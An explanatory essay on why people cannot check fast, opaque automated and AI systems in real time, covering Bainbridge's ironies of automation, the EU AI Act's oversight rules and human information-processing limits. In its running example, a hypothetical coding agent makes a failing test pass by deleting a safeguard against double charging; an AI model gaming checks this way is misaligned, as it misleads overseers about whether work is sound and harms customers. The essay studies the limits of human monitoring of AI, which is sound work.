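# The capacity problem: why people cannot check fast, opaque AI systems in real time

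## What a human monitor is asked to do

The capacity problem is that people cannot process enough information, quickly enough, to check the automated systems they supervise. A system may act faster than anyone can follow, weigh more factors than anyone can hold in mind, or, often, both. The philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan, named the problem in 2019, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already argued in 1983 that people who supervise automation are given an impossible task. The problem arises wherever a person has to catch a machine's mistakes, from autopilots and stock trading to the risk scores that judges read and the AI programs that write software.

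A human monitor watches an automated system and must notice and correct its faults. For example, a developer might monitor four coding agents working on an online shop. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out many steps, with little or no human input between them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes such agents as already widely used to produce software, run business activities and handle personal chores.

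Suppose that the agent on the payment code meets a failing test and gets it to pass by deleting a safeguard against charging a customer twice. The developer first has to notice the deletion, which may be one change among hundreds that afternoon. Then she has to diagnose it. Perhaps the safeguard was redundant anyway; perhaps the agent's later changes now depend on its absence. And she has to intervene, by stopping the agent and restoring the code, before the new version reaches customers. A real-time check is a check that she finishes early enough to stop or reverse the action before it does harm, so the three steps have to fit into the time available:

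$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{intervene}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the action to the harm. A slower check may still be useful because it can show how to repair the code, but it comes too late for the customer who has paid twice. Zerilli and colleagues include much the same condition in what they call meaningful human control, which requires that operators be able to correct the system or abort what it is doing soon enough to avert the worst effects.

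Some faults appear only across a series of actions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that employees wanted, but it lost money over the month because it kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that no single wrong output caused the failure. A person approving the discounts one by one might well have found each of them reasonable. To catch this kind of fault, the monitor has to follow the whole sequence, which takes longer than looking at its parts.

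### From operator to monitor

Research on people and machines began with manual work such as flying aircraft, steering ships, driving and running industrial plants. Automation took over the routine part of that work and left people to supervise. Much of a pilot's job is now watching instruments for signs that the automation has gone wrong. Financial traders largely set strategies and monitor how computers execute them. In a car with "Level 2" automation, on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of 0 to 5, drivers can take their hands and feet off the controls but must keep their eyes on the road.

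Programming is also shifting from writing code to checking code that agents write. A developer reviewing an agent's function has to work out from the code why each line is there, which they would already know if they had written it. Monitors have to gather separately much of the information that operators pick up by doing a task, and they usually do so while the system keeps running.

The machine has changed as well. Older automation mostly followed rules that engineers had written down, so a monitor could at least in principle compare its behavior with those rules. The language model inside a coding agent is a neural network, a very long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns numbers representing an input into numbers representing an output. A large model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, in that chain. They are set by a training procedure, not by hand, which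 adjusts them over a great many examples until the model produces the desired outputs. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of a longer one, and the model produces its output one token at a time. The developer can read the tokens but has no written rules to compare them with.

### Four difficulties, and why capacity stands apart

Zerilli and colleagues use "the control problem" to mean the tendency of people in charge of a reliable machine to become complacent, over-reliant or too timid to contradict it. Drawing on Bainbridge, they divide the monitor's difficulties into four kinds.

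The capacity problem arises when a system does too much, too fast, for a person to check. A clear example is high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell faster than anyone can track. While someone diagnoses and repairs a failure, the system may execute many more trades, some of which may exploit that failure. In the inequality above, $t_{\text{harm}}$ has shrunk to a fraction of a second, while the left-hand side has not changed.

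A monitor's attention fails when too little happens. A driver in a Level 2 car may watch an uneventful road for an hour and then have to react at once. Neville Stanton, who studies driving and automation, compared the experience to watching paint dry.

The attitude difficulty is that people trust the system too much. Washington, D.C. introduced a risk-assessment system in 2004 and used it for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. The AI Now Institute, a research group, attributed this to a long-held assumption that somebody had rigorously validated the system. The people relying on it had time to question it but saw no reason to.

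Finally, a monitor must stay in practice, because skills fade without use. Even an experienced plant operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may no longer be able to run the plant well by hand when the controller fails.

Zerilli and colleagues regard these difficulties as aspects of one problem, but capacity differs from the rest because a better monitor can do little about it. A monitor who never tired, distrusted the machine and practised the manual task every morning would hardly be affected by the attention, attitude and currency difficulties. She would still face the capacity problem, because it depends on her speed relative to the machine's, which diligence and suspicion barely change. Reliability also affects the difficulties differently. People watching a visibly unreliable system stay more alert, and experiments have found that they detect more of its failures,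 so the attitude difficulty eases as the machine gets worse. But a fast system that fails frequently gives the monitor more faults to diagnose in the same time.

The capacity problem also worsens the other difficulties. Zerilli and colleagues expect it to strengthen people's tendency to overvalue a machine's output. This is plausible, because a monitor who cannot evaluate a decision has little to go on except the machine's record, which is usually good. The problem seems likely to weaken monitors' skills too, though Zerilli and colleagues do not claim this. Bainbridge held that people develop working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on whether it was effective. A monitor who cannot tell whether a decision was right gets no such feedback, so she learns little from watching.

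Zerilli and colleagues distinguish the capacity problem from the problem of attitude, but they devote most of their paper to attitude, as most research in the field has done. The evidence they assemble on complacency therefore does not by itself establish the capacity problem. A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it reached its output even with full access to it, and they doubt that opacity is quite as great an obstacle to understanding as the capacity problem seems to imply. They still call the capacity problem formidable, and say that even a fully proficient technician would be reluctant to work through the logic behind a neural network's output.

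### The monitor in law

Legislators have given this monitor a good deal to do. The most prominent case is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. These are, broadly, AI systems that are regulated products or safety components of them, and systems for certain sensitive uses, among them the administration of justice and access to education. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply it in a form that enables the people assigned to oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

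- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on the system's output;
- interpret that output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
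- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

This is close to the developer's job, since the overseer also has to notice, diagnose and intervene. The article adds a warning about excessive trust. It requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, but it does not specify how many decisions one person may have to oversee or how much time each should get. The stop button helps with $t_{\text{intervene}}$, which is often already the shortest of the three intervals, but someone still has to know when to press it.

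Under one provision, an organisation that uses a system to identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Here $t_{\text{harm}}$ is as long as the checkers need, because the organisation cannot act until they finish. But the two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law deems it disproportionate, and in those settings a wrong identification can deprive someone of their liberty.

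Article 14 does not yet apply. The high-risk obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, came into force six days before that date and postponed them. The legislators said compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* calls these stand-alone systems and systems embedded in products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers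 of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The developer's four agents may fall outside these requirements. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. They also judge the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to run largely without people.

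### Whether people can do what the rules assume

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, objects to the premise of such rules. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and finds two flaws. First, the policies assume that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively, but the evidence suggests that people cannot do so reliably. Second, this assumption lends legitimacy to faulty tools, because an agency can justify an algorithm it could not otherwise have defended by pointing to a human overseer who provides reassurance but little protection.

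The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's comments in the *Financial Times* on Google's bans of Gmail accounts. Part of his complaint was that the people who oversee such algorithms have many cases to review on a tight schedule, which is an everyday form of the capacity problem.

Green was writing about the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Article 26 of the adopted version goes further, requiring organisations that deploy high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This is an improvement, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because Zerilli and colleagues report that over-reliance affects experts about as much as novices and largely resists training. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on warnings when it allowed judges to consult COMPAS,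 a program that estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend, on condition that they received a list of cautions about the tool. Zerilli and colleagues considered it an open question whether such measures work.

There is still a case for keeping the human overseer, and Green does not propose simply abandoning oversight. Some decisions call for judgement about an individual. A statistical tool treats a defendant or a family as an instance of a pattern, and someone has to be able to consider what the pattern leaves out. People also sometimes catch the machine's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program scores calls to a child-welfare hotline for risk, staff overrode many of its mistaken scores.

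But in the same county, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks found that caseworkers felt tempted to adjust their own risk estimates towards the model's. Both findings can be true, and the working conditions probably account for a good part of the success. Hotline staff consider one call at a time and can compare the score with the caller's account. The developer with four agents has neither advantage unless someone arranges her work to provide it. Green argues that before a public agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can perform the oversight it plans. He would then give the public the chance to review that case and reject it.

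## Bainbridge's argument that the monitor's task is impossible

Lisanne Bainbridge made her argument in a five-page paper, *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about process plants, where equipment continuously regulates variables such as temperature and flow, but it also takes examples from aircraft flight decks. In a process plant, a computer might handle normal running and shut-down, while people handle start-up and anything abnormal.

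Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a set of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". She argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. One would expect operators to matter less after automation, since engineers may automate a plant because they regard its operators as unreliable and inefficient. But designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave operators whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that may come with little support. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, credit Bainbridge with a stronger definition, in which an irony is a solution that makes its problem worse, but she claimed only that automation may do this.

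After automation, operators monitor the automatic system, and when it fails they call someone more experienced or take over themselves. Bainbridge argues that the monitoring is impossible.

### The argument step by step

Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. The plant's owners installed the computer because it can do the job better than the operator.
2. Where designers can fully specify the decisions, the computer makes them more quickly than a person can, takes more dimensions into account and applies more accurately specified criteria.
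3. So the operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly.
4. She can therefore only judge, at what Bainbridge calls a meta-level, whether its decisions are acceptable.
5. But if the owners brought in the computer because human judgement and intuitive reasoning were not adequate for these decisions, she has no sound basis for saying which of them to accept.

Bainbridge concludes: "The human monitor has been given an impossible task."

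Suppose a controller reads 200 sensors and resets 40 valves every second. The operator cannot repeat one second's calculation before the next settings arrive, so she judges whether the settings look reasonable. If one valve is unusually far open, the controller has either made a mistake or responded correctly to a combination of readings that she would never have considered. She cannot tell which by intuition, because the owners bought the controller to handle combinations that people miss.

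Bainbridge's argument involves two separate limits on the operator, speed and judgement. Given a stored record, the written rules and a free week, she could find any mistake in that second of control, but the extra time would not improve her judgement. The point about judgement applies only where a plant was automated because human judgement was inadequate, and owners often automate for other reasons, such as to save wages or to spare people dull work. In those plants the operator's judgement is good but she is too slow, so the argument shows only that she cannot check in real time.

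Bainbridge's argument assumes that the automated system follows written rules a person could check, and neural networks have no such rules. It is separate from her claim, based on vigilance experiments, that nobody can watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour.

### Her condition for detailed monitoring

Bainbridge did allow that an operator could monitor a computer's decisions in detail. The computer would have to use methods and criteria the operator can follow, and decide slowly enough for her to keep up, even if another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a result cannot trace back through the decisions to find out how far she does agree.

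For the developer with four coding agents, this would mean agents that approach a problem roughly as she would and wait for her to keep up. She would probably have to stop running four at once. The system's owner gives up some of the speed and sophistication that justified buying it, and possibly more. Bainbridge cites a 1980 conference talk by A. R. Ephrath, who reported that a system performed worse with computer aid because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. One talk is thin evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, because a monitor who can verify a decision only by making it again still has all her old work and must also compare the results.

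Boeing did not try to meet the condition with the 737 MAX. It added software to smooth out differences between the MAX and earlier 737s, and insisted that pilots moving from the older models needed no training. Hollnagel and Dekker report that neither pilots nor airlines knew the software existed. Pilots therefore could not have followed its method, however slowly it worked. The software forced the nose down in two fatal accidents.

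### Taking over from the machine

A monitor who notices a fault still has to diagnose it and bring the process under control. Bainbridge thought automation made monitors less able to do either.

Experienced operators move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. Timing is among the first skills an operator loses when she falls out of practice. If the process starts to swing after she takes over, she cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her correction.

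In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Barry Strauch, an accident investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes nearly the same sequence aboard a cruise ship. Two captains gave the automatic navigation system settings that did not suit the sea, raised its steering limit to silence some alarms, and handed the watch to the second mate. The ship began to turn more and more sharply. The mate, who did not know about the settings, switched to manual steering, as operators are taught to do, and made the swings worse. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people aboard.

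The mate also lacked a current picture of what the ship was doing. Bainbridge observed that operators running a plant by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they formed predictions and provisional decisions to use later. A monitor who has to act at once has none of these and works from minimum information. In the inequality from the previous section, $t_{\text{diagnose}}$ may include the half hour she needs to become as well informed as someone who had been running the plant all along.

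Bainbridge therefore matched the response to the speed of the failure:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically.
- If the process can run on safely for several minutes, an operator can shut it down by hand once she has worked out what is happening.
- If there is less time than that, operators may be able to "buy time" with responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they need little thought, and automatic equipment should make whatever actions they cannot fit in.
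- If the failure takes only seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, only a reliable automatic response will do. Where engineers cannot provide one and the costs of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

A developer can usually pause a coding agent with little disruption, and so is in a better position than a pilot, who cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air to think. But pausing helps only with actions that have not yet taken effect.

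Evidence collected since 1983 mostly supports Bainbridge's claim that skills deteriorate when they aren't used. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, review a study of colonoscopy at several medical centres. After doctors began using AI to help them find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, the detection rate in procedures done without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so a change in patients or in effort could account for part of the fall. In flight simulators, pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the cognitive skills that manual flying requires. Practising the hand movements may therefore not be enough to keep a monitor competent, since the skill she needs most is diagnosis.

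Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Some regulators now require something similar. In the United States, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the preceding 90 days. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of set responses.

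She also expected the most successful systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to intervene. Gan and Gan explain why organisations may do the reverse. They consider staff who work alongside a machine checker, a tool that looks for errors automatically. Let $m$ be the chance of missing an error while the checker is working, $K$ the staff's own skill and $G$ the quality of the checker's information. More skill lowers $m$, but in their model it lowers $m$ by less when the checker is better:

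$$\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial K\,\partial G} > 0$$

An organisation that improves its checker therefore gains less from paying for staff practice, so it cuts back on practice even if its managers foresee the loss of skill. In a worked illustration, a better checker raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while it is running. When the checker first breaks down, staff who had the better one find 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75.0 percent for staff who had the worse one. The gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods of retraining, but that is too late to catch errors missed on the first day. These figures come from assumptions, not from a workplace, and Gan and Gan note that some tools make expert interpretation more valuable instead of less.

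Hollnagel and Dekker point to an assumption that Bainbridge did not address explicitly, the "substitution principle", which is the belief that designers can replace a person with a machine without changing anything else. Skill decay is a clear counterexample, because it changes the operator who remains.

### Checking an answer without producing it

Bainbridge's argument is weakest where she infers from the computer's speed that the operator cannot check its decisions. She assumes that checking a decision requires working it out again, which is often not the case.

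A computer might plan a van's round from a depot to ten addresses and back. There are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ orders in which to visit them, too many for a dispatcher to compare in a working lifetime. But she can check in a few minutes that the proposed round fits into the driver's shift, by ticking off the ten addresses and adding up eleven travel times. She does not need to know how the computer chose the order or how many others it considered. She also does not need a good instinct for routes, because the check relies on addition. This answers the points about both judgement and speed.

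The monitor can quickly check whether the round is short enough, but to check that it is the shortest possible, she would have to rule out every alternative or follow a mathematical proof that does. The difficulty of checking therefore depends on what the computer claims, and a monitor is in a strong position only when a quick test covers everything she cares about.

Software is a harder case. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about Bainbridge's paper, pairs it with Kernighan's law, the maxim that debugging is twice as hard as writing the code in the first place. A programmer who writes the cleverest code she can is therefore not clever enough to debug it. The maxim is a joke based on some experience, and it concerns finding the cause of a fault rather than noticing the fault. A test may show within seconds that a customer has paid twice, but finding the cause may take all afternoon.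 Quick tests can therefore shorten $t_{\text{notice}}$ without shortening $t_{\text{diagnose}}$.

Tests also miss whatever their writers did not think of. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's ironies to AI agents in a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They report that experienced developers tend to assume code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small programs that run one piece of code and compare the result with the expected one. A developer who looked only at the test result would have mistaken the deletion of the safeguard against double charging for a repair.

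### Watching outcomes instead of methods

A human monitor can also check the results of a computer's decisions without knowing how it made them. Bainbridge recommended this approach for computers that check people. Unless the job requires a fixed sequence of operations, she wrote, the computer should check the effects of a person's actions, because this assumes nothing about the person's strategy. Similarly, an operator watching a controller needs to know a tank's temperature limits, but not how the controller keeps within them. In batch production, where the right temperature changes from hour to hour, the operator also needs training or a display that shows the current target. Bainbridge noted that a computer able to generate the right values should also be able to do the monitoring.

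Outcomes are a poor guide when they arrive late. A judge who relies on a risk score and releases a defendant learns that the score was wrong only if he reoffends, when the harm has already happened. If she detains him, she never learns whether he would have reoffended.

An outcome can also look right while the system is failing. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for its effects until the fault becomes too large to correct. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet, about 300 miles from San Francisco. The autopilot held the course by steering increasingly hard against the uneven thrust, so anyone checking only the course would have seen nothing wrong. When the autopilot reached its limit, it disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive that brought it within seconds of hitting the sea before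 the pilots recovered. Investigators faulted the captain for not monitoring his flight instruments properly, so a fuller check might have caught the problem. But that check would have had to cover the autopilot's method, including how hard it was steering to hold the course.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and need to follow the work while it is going on. But they also say that agents generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. If both claims are right, users cannot reliably check an agent's work either during the process or afterwards, which is very nearly Bainbridge's position.

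### Machines that may need no monitor

Few drivers check each gear change in a car with an automatic gearbox. A machine that is far better than its monitor may be better off without one, because monitors make mistakes too. Let $e$ be the share of the machine's decisions that are faulty and $d$ the catch rate, the chance that a review of a faulty decision recognises the fault. Let $f$ be the chance that the monitor wrongly overrules a correct decision. If she corrects every fault she recognises, and the two kinds of mistake are equally costly, she reduces the total number of mistakes only if

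$$e\,d > (1-e)\,f$$

Suppose the machine is wrong once in 10,000 decisions and the monitor catches half its errors. In a million decisions, the machine makes 100 errors and she corrects 50. She also reviews 999,900 correct decisions, and if she overrules more than 50 of them, about one in 20,000, she introduces more errors than she corrects. Few people are consistent enough to stay below that rate. A monitor is easier to justify where a missed error could destroy the plant and a needless override would lose an hour's production, so the comparison has to include the severity of errors as well as their number.

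Removing the monitor avoids the problem Bainbridge describes, but only because nobody is then checking the machine in real time. Somebody still has to establish that the machine is good enough. That takes a long record of decisions that people have checked by some slower means, and the record provides little evidence about conditions it does not cover. Bainbridge expected people to stay involved, partly because some modes of operation are not worth the cost of automating and partly because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

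Bainbridge's conclusion is too strong for work like the delivery round, where a quick and complete test exists, and for slow processes in which people's judgement is sound and the results show up before any damage is done. It holds for high-frequency trading, where the trade is complete before anyone has read it. The argument about speed does not apply to the risk score, since a judge may have days to consider it, but the argument about judgement does apply if the court adopted the tool because judges predict badly. The conclusion holds for only part of a coding agent's work. The developer can test much of it with little effort, but to catch a deleted safeguard that no test covers, she has to read and understand the change before it goes live.

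### What later reviews found

Two reviews have examined how far engineers have dealt with the ironies. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) studied cases from three domains that depend on technology. Computers had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained. They also found new ones in cloud computing, where computing power is so cheap that developers can bypass company procedures, which can make systems less dependable. They concluded that the more people depend on technology and push it to its limits, the more they need skilled, well-practised staff as a last line of defence. Because they used published or reported cases, they could not say how widespread the problems were.

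Strauch thought the ironies could never be resolved. Developers cannot promise a system free of anomalies, so the public and regulators will keep demanding human operators, who will still have the difficulties Bainbridge described. In three airliner accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, the crews left airspeed to the automatic throttle and did not notice that the speed was wrong. In the 2009 crash, near Amsterdam, the crew had selected 144 knots and the speed fell to 107. Strauch found the repetition significant because accident reports circulate widely in aviation and the industry usually changes its training or procedures in response. He also thought designers were adding more functions than operators could learn. A 2013 review by the US Federal Aviation Administration found that pilots in many cases trained themselves on the automation during ordinary flights.

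These accidents support Bainbridge's points about attention, skill and takeover more than her argument that the monitor's task is impossible. The correct airspeed was a single number that any of the three crews could have read. In another of Strauch's cases, controllers of an oil pipeline in Michigan misread the alarms from a rupture for more than 17 hours and twice restarted the pumps, which sent more oil into a river. They had plenty of time to diagnose the problem correctly. Accident files are unlikely to show the capacity problem on its own, because investigators can more easily fault a pilot for missing an airspeed than for failing to repeat a computer's calculations.

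Accidents have become rarer since Bainbridge wrote, which is the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of her argument. Strauch notes that two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States at that time. When he wrote, the country's most recent fatal accident involving a commercial jet was in 2013. He credits better hardware and software, procedures, oversight and training, along with devices that warn pilots of terrain, storms and other aircraft. Those devices do part of the monitoring and warn pilots early enough to act.

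## How fast a person can take in information and decide

Bainbridge argued that computers can decide faster than their operators, but she did not say how fast operators decide. Psychologists had been measuring this since the early 1950s in bits, a unit from communication theory. Their results give a rough idea of how much information a person monitoring a system can take in and act on each second.

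### Measuring uncertainty in bits

A bit is the amount of uncertainty that the answer to a yes-or-no question removes when both answers are equally likely. Suppose one of the developer's four agents has stopped, and it could equally well be any of them. She can find it with two questions, each of which halves the possibilities, so learning which one it is gives her two bits. In general, a message that had probability $P$ carries

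$$I = -\log_2 P$$

bits, so unlikely messages carry more. If the agents' tests pass 99 times in 100, the developer gets about 0.014 bits from a pass and 6.6 bits from a failure. The average over many test runs, called the entropy, is only 0.08 bits per run.

To turn this into a speed, researchers ask how many different things a person could do in the next second, and how likely each one is. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, work through the case of a typist copying a manuscript. They count only differences that matter to the task. A different key changes the text, but a keystroke that lasts 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters a word and about one bit a character, that gives

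$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

A keyboard with 32 equally likely keys would give five bits a character, but English text carries far less because readers can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that each letter carries only about one bit. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which also gives about 10 bits, since $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$.

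### How firm the figure of 10 is

Zheng at first did not believe the result, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, so she searched a century of literature for other cases. She and Meister ended up with estimates from laboratory experiments, competitions and everyday activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes (world record) | 4.9 |
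| Choice reactions in the laboratory | about 5 |
| Tetris, top-ranked players | about 7 |
| StarCraft, professional players | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Quick, accurate hand movements in the laboratory | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards (world record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
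| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The highest of these figures is about ten times the lowest, so "10 bits a second" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister consider many of the figures reliable only to within a factor of two. For StarCraft, a fast strategy game, they list 10 bits a second but elsewhere calculate 16.7 for the height of a battle. Several of the figures come from champions, and an ordinary person monitoring an AI system is probably slower.

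The estimates vary partly because researchers count different things. A reader's eyes rest on a spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and take in seven to nine letters. That is 28 to 45 letters a second, or 28 to 45 bits a second at one bit per letter. The speech figure of 39 bits a second comes from an analysis of speech sounds and includes some redundancy. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites a separate estimate of about 13 bits a second for words.

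The object-recognition figure comes from a 1956 experiment in which Sziklai showed 50 people frames of 16 line drawings for half a second. Everyone recognised at least one object, most people recognised two, and only one person ever recognised three. If people know about 1,000 easily pictured nouns, naming one object takes about 10 bits, so two objects in half a second comes to 40 bits a second. But this leaves out the time people needed to say the names, and most of them missed 14 of the 16 drawings.

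The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can carry about 1.6 billion bits a second, but people discard nearly all of that information. This is a reason for caution about a claim in *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for work shared between people and agents, that a good dashboard or diagram conveys orders of magnitude more bits per second than prose. A diagram may well deliver that many bits to the eye, but Sziklai's participants used very few of the bits in front of them. A good diagram more likely helps someone monitoring an AI system by putting the two or three facts that matter where she looks first.

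### Choosing among known responses

In 1952, W. E. Hick timed people as they pressed the key that matched whichever lamp had just lit up. He used between two and ten lamps, and found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of their number. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment a year later, measured the choices in bits, and got a straight line. The result is known as Hick's law:

$$RT = a + b\log_2 n$$

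Here $RT$ is the reaction time, $n$ is the number of equally likely alternatives, $a$ is a fixed time for seeing the signal and moving the hand, and $b$ is the extra time for each bit. (Hick used $n+1$, to allow for no lamp lighting.) At 5 bits a second, $b$ is 0.2 seconds, so each doubling of the number of lamps adds 0.2 seconds. If $a$ is also 0.2 seconds, a person takes 0.4 seconds to choose between two lamps, 0.6 seconds with four and 0.8 seconds with eight.

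The value of $b$ depends heavily on the task. In *Human information processing in complex networks*, Lynn, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2019) showed people a series of 1,500 patterns of highlighted squares and asked them to press the corresponding keys. They varied how predictable the next pattern was. Across 177 people, each additional bit of unpredictability added only 32 milliseconds to people's response time, about a sixth of the 0.2 seconds above. This may be partly because the position of each highlighted square directly indicated which key to press.

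Hick's law describes how long people take to choose when they know all the options beforehand and have learned which response goes with which signal. If it held for 1,024 alternatives, choosing one would take only 2.2 seconds. But a developer who finds a deleted safeguard has no list of possible explanations and no signal that identifies the right one. She may need a second to notice the deletion and an hour to diagnose it, and Hick's law applies, at best, to the noticing.

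### A few items at a time

People can keep only a few things in mind while they work with them. George Miller's 1956 review, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, describes a set of experiments in which people could repeat back about nine binary digits or about five one-syllable English words. Nine binary digits contain 9 bits, while five words drawn from a list of 1,000 contain about 50, so working memory is limited by the number of items, or "chunks", rather than by the amount of information in them. Miller put the limit at about seven chunks, and Nelson Cowan later argued for about four when people cannot group or rehearse the material.

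People have trouble checking a system that weighs more factors than they can hold in mind. Four factors form six pairs, but twenty form 190, and the two factors in any pair might affect each other. A person monitoring the system can keep all twenty on a screen so she doesn't have to remember them, but she can still compare only a few at once.

*Artificial Stupidity*, a paper about giving machines human limits, lists another bottleneck, the "psychological refractory period", a delay in responding to a second signal that comes soon after a first. Charles Telford demonstrated it in 1931 by asking people to press a key whenever they heard a sound. They took about a quarter of a second to respond when the sounds were one second apart, and about a third of a second when they were half a second apart.

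The usual explanation is that people can perceive a second signal while they deal with the first, but cannot choose a response to it until they have chosen a response to the first. Suppose each choice takes 0.3 seconds and the second signal arrives 0.1 seconds after the first. The second choice then starts 0.2 seconds late.

A wait of that length can matter to a driver, but the developer would hardly notice it. She has more trouble with longer judgements, which also have to queue. Zheng and Meister point out that people pursue only one line of thought at a time, even when the task involves no physical movement. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining several at once would be a great advantage. If two agents each need ten minutes of the developer's judgement, she needs twenty minutes, plus any time she loses switching between them.

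### The objection from unconscious control

Zheng and Meister apply their limit to movement as well as to perception and thought. The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski objected to this in a published Comment. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises their view that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information throughput. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting movements such as standing, walking and recovering from a stumble would lead to "a vastly higher bit rate".

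Researchers usually measure the body's capacity by having people move quickly and accurately between targets. *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011) argues that this misses much of what a body with 640 muscles can do.

The two sides partly disagree about what to count. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the measured rate rises when movements are recorded more finely, so they use the task to determine which differences matter. This works for typing but not for dancing, which they leave out. Jiang explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) that Zheng and Meister's method counts a player's decision to turn one face of a Rubik's cube, but not the grip, muscle coordination and touch involved in turning it.

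Still, the objection has merit, because Zheng and Meister's figure probably understates what the whole nervous system does. When someone trips, dozens of small corrections determine whether they fall, so those corrections matter to the outcome, which is Zheng and Meister's own test.

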